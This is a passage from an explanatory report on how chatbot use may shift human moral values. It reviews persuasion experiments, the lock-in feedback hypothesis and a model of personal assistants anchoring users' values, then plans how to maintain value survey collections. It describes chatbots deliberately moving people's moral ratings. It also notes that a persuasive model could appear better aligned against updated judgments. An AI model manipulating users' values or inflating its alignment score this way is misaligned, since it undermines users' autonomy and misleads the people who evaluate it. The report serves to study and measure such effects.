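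A person who has just talked to a chatbot may give different answers than they would later, so anyone collecting a baseline should ask participants about their AI use that day and leave a gap between that use and the questions. The experiment can't show what happens after hundreds of conversations. The control group also read AI output, so the experiment measured only the effect of talking to an AI, not the effect of reading its text.

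*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found a longer-lasting effect from deliberate persuasion. Fifty-three people in Hong Kong rated the immorality of scenarios such as a manager promoting an underperforming relative. A chatbot argued for leniency if someone's rating was above 5 on a nine-point scale, and for strictness if it was below 5.

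Among the 47 people who returned about two weeks later, the average rating of scenarios where the chatbot had urged leniency fell from 7.5 to 7.0 after the conversation and to 6.8 at the follow-up. Ratings of scenarios that people had discussed with a neutral chatbot went from 5.6 to 5.5 and then 5.4. Where the chatbot had pushed for higher ratings, they rose from 3.2 to 4.7 by the follow-up, but only 26 people had given any rating low enough for it to do so.

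The result could also reflect regression to the mean, because the chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale and extreme ratings tend to be less extreme the second time anyway. The average for the neutral scenarios might not reveal this effect, since it was near the middle and changes among the high and low ratings could have cancelled out. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that rule out this explanation, but a stronger test would randomly choose the direction of persuasion for every rating.

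The title's claim about lasting changes in moral values also goes too far. People rated the same scenarios they had discussed, and the effect on how severely they would punish the wrongdoer was inconsistent. A person may judge one manager differently because of a new argument about that case, without changing their general view of nepotism. Two weeks is also shorter than the five to ten months after which most of the effect had disappeared in Hackenburg and colleagues' study of political persuasion.

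### The lock-in hypothesis

None of these experiments covers the larger possibility that models learn people's views, repeat them back and then learn from the result. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this loop could make a population converge on beliefs that become very hard to change, even when false.

The mathematical model has N members, one AI and N − 1 people, who all estimate the same unknown quantity. Each person repeatedly takes noisy measurements of it. The AI learns from each person's belief with weight λ₁, and each person then learns from the AI's combined belief with weight λ₂. People treat the AI's belief as new evidence, although it already includes their own beliefs, so they count their own evidence twice and become too confident. The AI then learns from these overconfident beliefs.

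Each trip from people to the AI and back multiplies the recycled evidence by

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

If this number is 1 or less, everyone's estimate eventually reaches the truth. If it is above 1, the recycled evidence grows exponentially while new measurements arrive at a steady rate, so early errors outweigh anything people learn later. For example, in a group of 100 people, the number is 0.64 when both weights are 0.08, and the loop dies out. Raising both weights to 0.12 increases it to 1.44, which locks the group into its early errors.

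How easily a large population crosses the threshold depends on how the AI weighs people. If it gives everyone together the weight of a single source, λ₁ is 1/(N − 1), the number equals λ₂, and lock-in occurs only if people trust the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to trust each source less as a group grows. The model also assumes that there is a true answer, so it describes factual beliefs better than values.

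Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which 100 AI agents played people and repeatedly consulted another AI about four topics from a Reddit debating forum. On every topic, the agents' views converged near one end of the scale. This is weak evidence about people, because every agent ran on the same small model, GPT-4.1-Nano, and had instructions to update its view after consulting the other AI.

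Their evidence from real users comes from about 838,000 chatbot conversations in WildChat, the dataset described earlier. They measured the variety of concepts in users' messages, focusing on morality, politics and religion. Variety fell over time in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5. On their main measure, the trend also turned downwards at all three of the site's GPT version changes that they could test. When they followed individual heavy users, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two of these results were statistically significant. They call the findings early-stage evidence.

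The range of topics users raise can narrow without their beliefs narrowing. For example, if a new version refused more political questions, users might stop asking them but keep the same views. The site's users may also have changed. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) found that WildChat contains an unusually large share of expert users and automated requests, although Qiu and colleagues describe it as free of self-selection bias.

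Hicke and Tomlinson also followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot for six months in 2024. Changes in the user population were about three times as large as changes in individual users, mainly because newcomers behaved differently from earlier users. They studied the complexity and purpose of people's requests, so their results don't test lock-in directly, but they show that a trend in chat logs can appear even if few individuals change.

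People may also narrow their requests simply because they form habits. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) examined 7,955 WildChat users and found that they settled into their own ways of phrasing requests within a handful of conversations. Users started experimenting again when they switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, the opposite of what we would expect if requests simply narrowed after each new model. However, Qiu and colleagues did account for how far each heavy user was through their time on the site, and they measured concepts rather than phrasing.

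Lock-in is therefore plausible, but there is not yet good evidence that it has changed a population's values. A reference collection can help to test it if the project tracks the spread of answers as well as the average. If three people's answers move from 2, 4 and 6 to 3, 5 and 7, the average has risen but they disagree as much as before. If the answers instead become 3, 4 and 5, the people disagree less, though the average is unchanged. The lock-in hypothesis predicts this loss of disagreement, whereas Rahman and colleagues found a shift of the first kind.

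### Whether to freeze or renew a collection

Like a fixed capability baseline, a frozen collection can reveal gradual changes, because AI can't influence it after the collection date. If models are scored only against the latest judgments, a model that persuades people to agree with it will appear to have become better aligned. The new model in the two-by-two table would score 80% even if it had caused every change in the 2026 judgments.

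The case for renewing a collection is that people often change their values for good reasons. They learn new facts, hear from previously ignored groups, or face new questions. Greater acceptance of gay couples would count as drift if measured against a collection from 1981, the year of the first World Values Survey. A developer who trained models to remove that drift would be using old answers to resist a change that many people consider moral progress.

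Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model this risk for personal AI assistants. An assistant pulls its user's values, V, towards its stored picture of them, M. Experience pulls V towards E, the values that would suit current conditions best. Leaving out the influence of friends and random changes, each step moves the person's values by

α × (M − V) + w × (E − V)

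Here α is the strength of the assistant's pull and w is the strength of experience. If the assistant never updates M, and conditions have settled at E, the person's values come to rest at

V = (α × M + w × E) / (α + w)

When the two forces are equally strong, people stop halfway between their old values and those that suit the new conditions. Letting the assistant update M removes this permanent obstacle, though a slow update can still delay people. Tomašev and colleagues assume in their equations that E is best, but they do not claim that people morally ought to adopt it. The equations therefore show how an outdated target could hold people back, but not which changes to welcome.

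Tomašev and colleagues also draw on the philosophers L. A. Paul and Richard Pettigrew. Paul argues that some experiences transform what a person values. Anchoring the person to their present values might prevent that change. Pettigrew proposes that rational choice should give weight to a person's past, present and future values. This makes it hard to defend using only the oldest or only the newest collection as the standard.

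The best compromise is to freeze each wave for measurement but never use one as a permanent training target. A frozen wave forces people to keep old values only if a developer uses it to correct a model or managers treat every departure from it as a fault. The project should therefore report agreement with each wave separately and let the people with authority to set the model's values decide whether a change is welcome.

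### A maintenance plan

A useful collection needs a core of fixed items that people answer in every wave. The question, answer options, translation and any AI output that people judge should stay the same. The European Values Study's *Survey 2026* keeps its long-running questions and adds new ones on topics such as social and economic transformation. *Beyond Static Snapshots* (2026), which uses survey waves from China and the United States to test models of changing values, also separates questions that track values over time from questions on emerging issues. A project can do the same and calculate long-term change from the fixed core alone.

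When a change in method is unavoidable, the project should run the old and new methods together for one wave. Suppose 60% of people agreed with a statement in person in 2022, and 70% agree online in 2026. If a randomly chosen part of the 2026 sample answers in person and 64% agree, six of the ten points come from the change of method and four from a change in opinion. A wave should also include returning and new participants. Returning participants can show how individuals change, and comparing them with new participants can show whether they are just repeating answers they remember.

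Each provenance record should state a person's usual AI use, what they use AI for, and how recently they used it. The project should also ask about exposure at work and through other people. Someone who never uses a chatbot may still hear its phrases or arguments from colleagues, so "low exposure" is a more accurate label than "unexposed".

Comparing people with high and low exposure can suggest how much AI contributed to a change:

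extra change = change among high-exposure people − change among low-exposure people

If agreement with a statement rises from 50% to 62% among daily AI users and from 48% to 53% among people who rarely use AI, it has risen seven points more among the daily users. Detecting a difference that size with 80% power takes about 1,600 people per group in each wave if every wave uses new participants, and usually fewer if the survey follows the same people.

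The seven points aren't necessarily an effect of AI. People who avoid AI may be older, have different jobs or distrust technology, and their values might have changed at a different rate anyway. Earlier waves can show whether the two groups' values used to change at the same rate. People also change groups as they take up AI, so the project should keep each person's original classification as well as the current one. If AI influences the low-exposure group through other people, the comparison will understate the total effect.

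A randomised experiment would avoid much of the selection bias. Qiu and colleagues suggest a browser extension that alters a chatbot's output for randomly chosen users. A project could also pay some of its volunteers, chosen at random, to go without AI for a month, though that wouldn't reverse the effects of years of earlier use.

The project should keep some of its fixed items private to reduce benchmark leakage. Anyone can examine the public items, and outside researchers can inspect the private ones under an agreement. Testing a model through a company's servers reveals the items to that company, so the project should log every test and get the company to promise not to keep the data. If a new model's agreement with people rises on the public items but not on similar private ones, the project should suspect leakage.

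Before seeing each wave's results, the project should also write a rule for retiring items. The rule should retire any item that has leaked or that people no longer understand in the same way. For example, "Should a company tell customers that they are talking to a bot?" might have meant a simple menu system to someone in 2019 and a fluent AI agent to someone in 2026. The project can check for such changes by asking a sample of people what they think the question means.

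A change in people's answers is never a reason to retire an item, because the collection exists to detect such changes. Near-unanimous agreement isn't a reason either, because when 98% of people give the same answer, a fall in that share can be a clear warning. Before retiring an item, the project should ask it alongside its replacement for one wave. It should keep all the old answers and publish the long-term result with and without the retired item, so that readers can see whether retiring it changed the trend.
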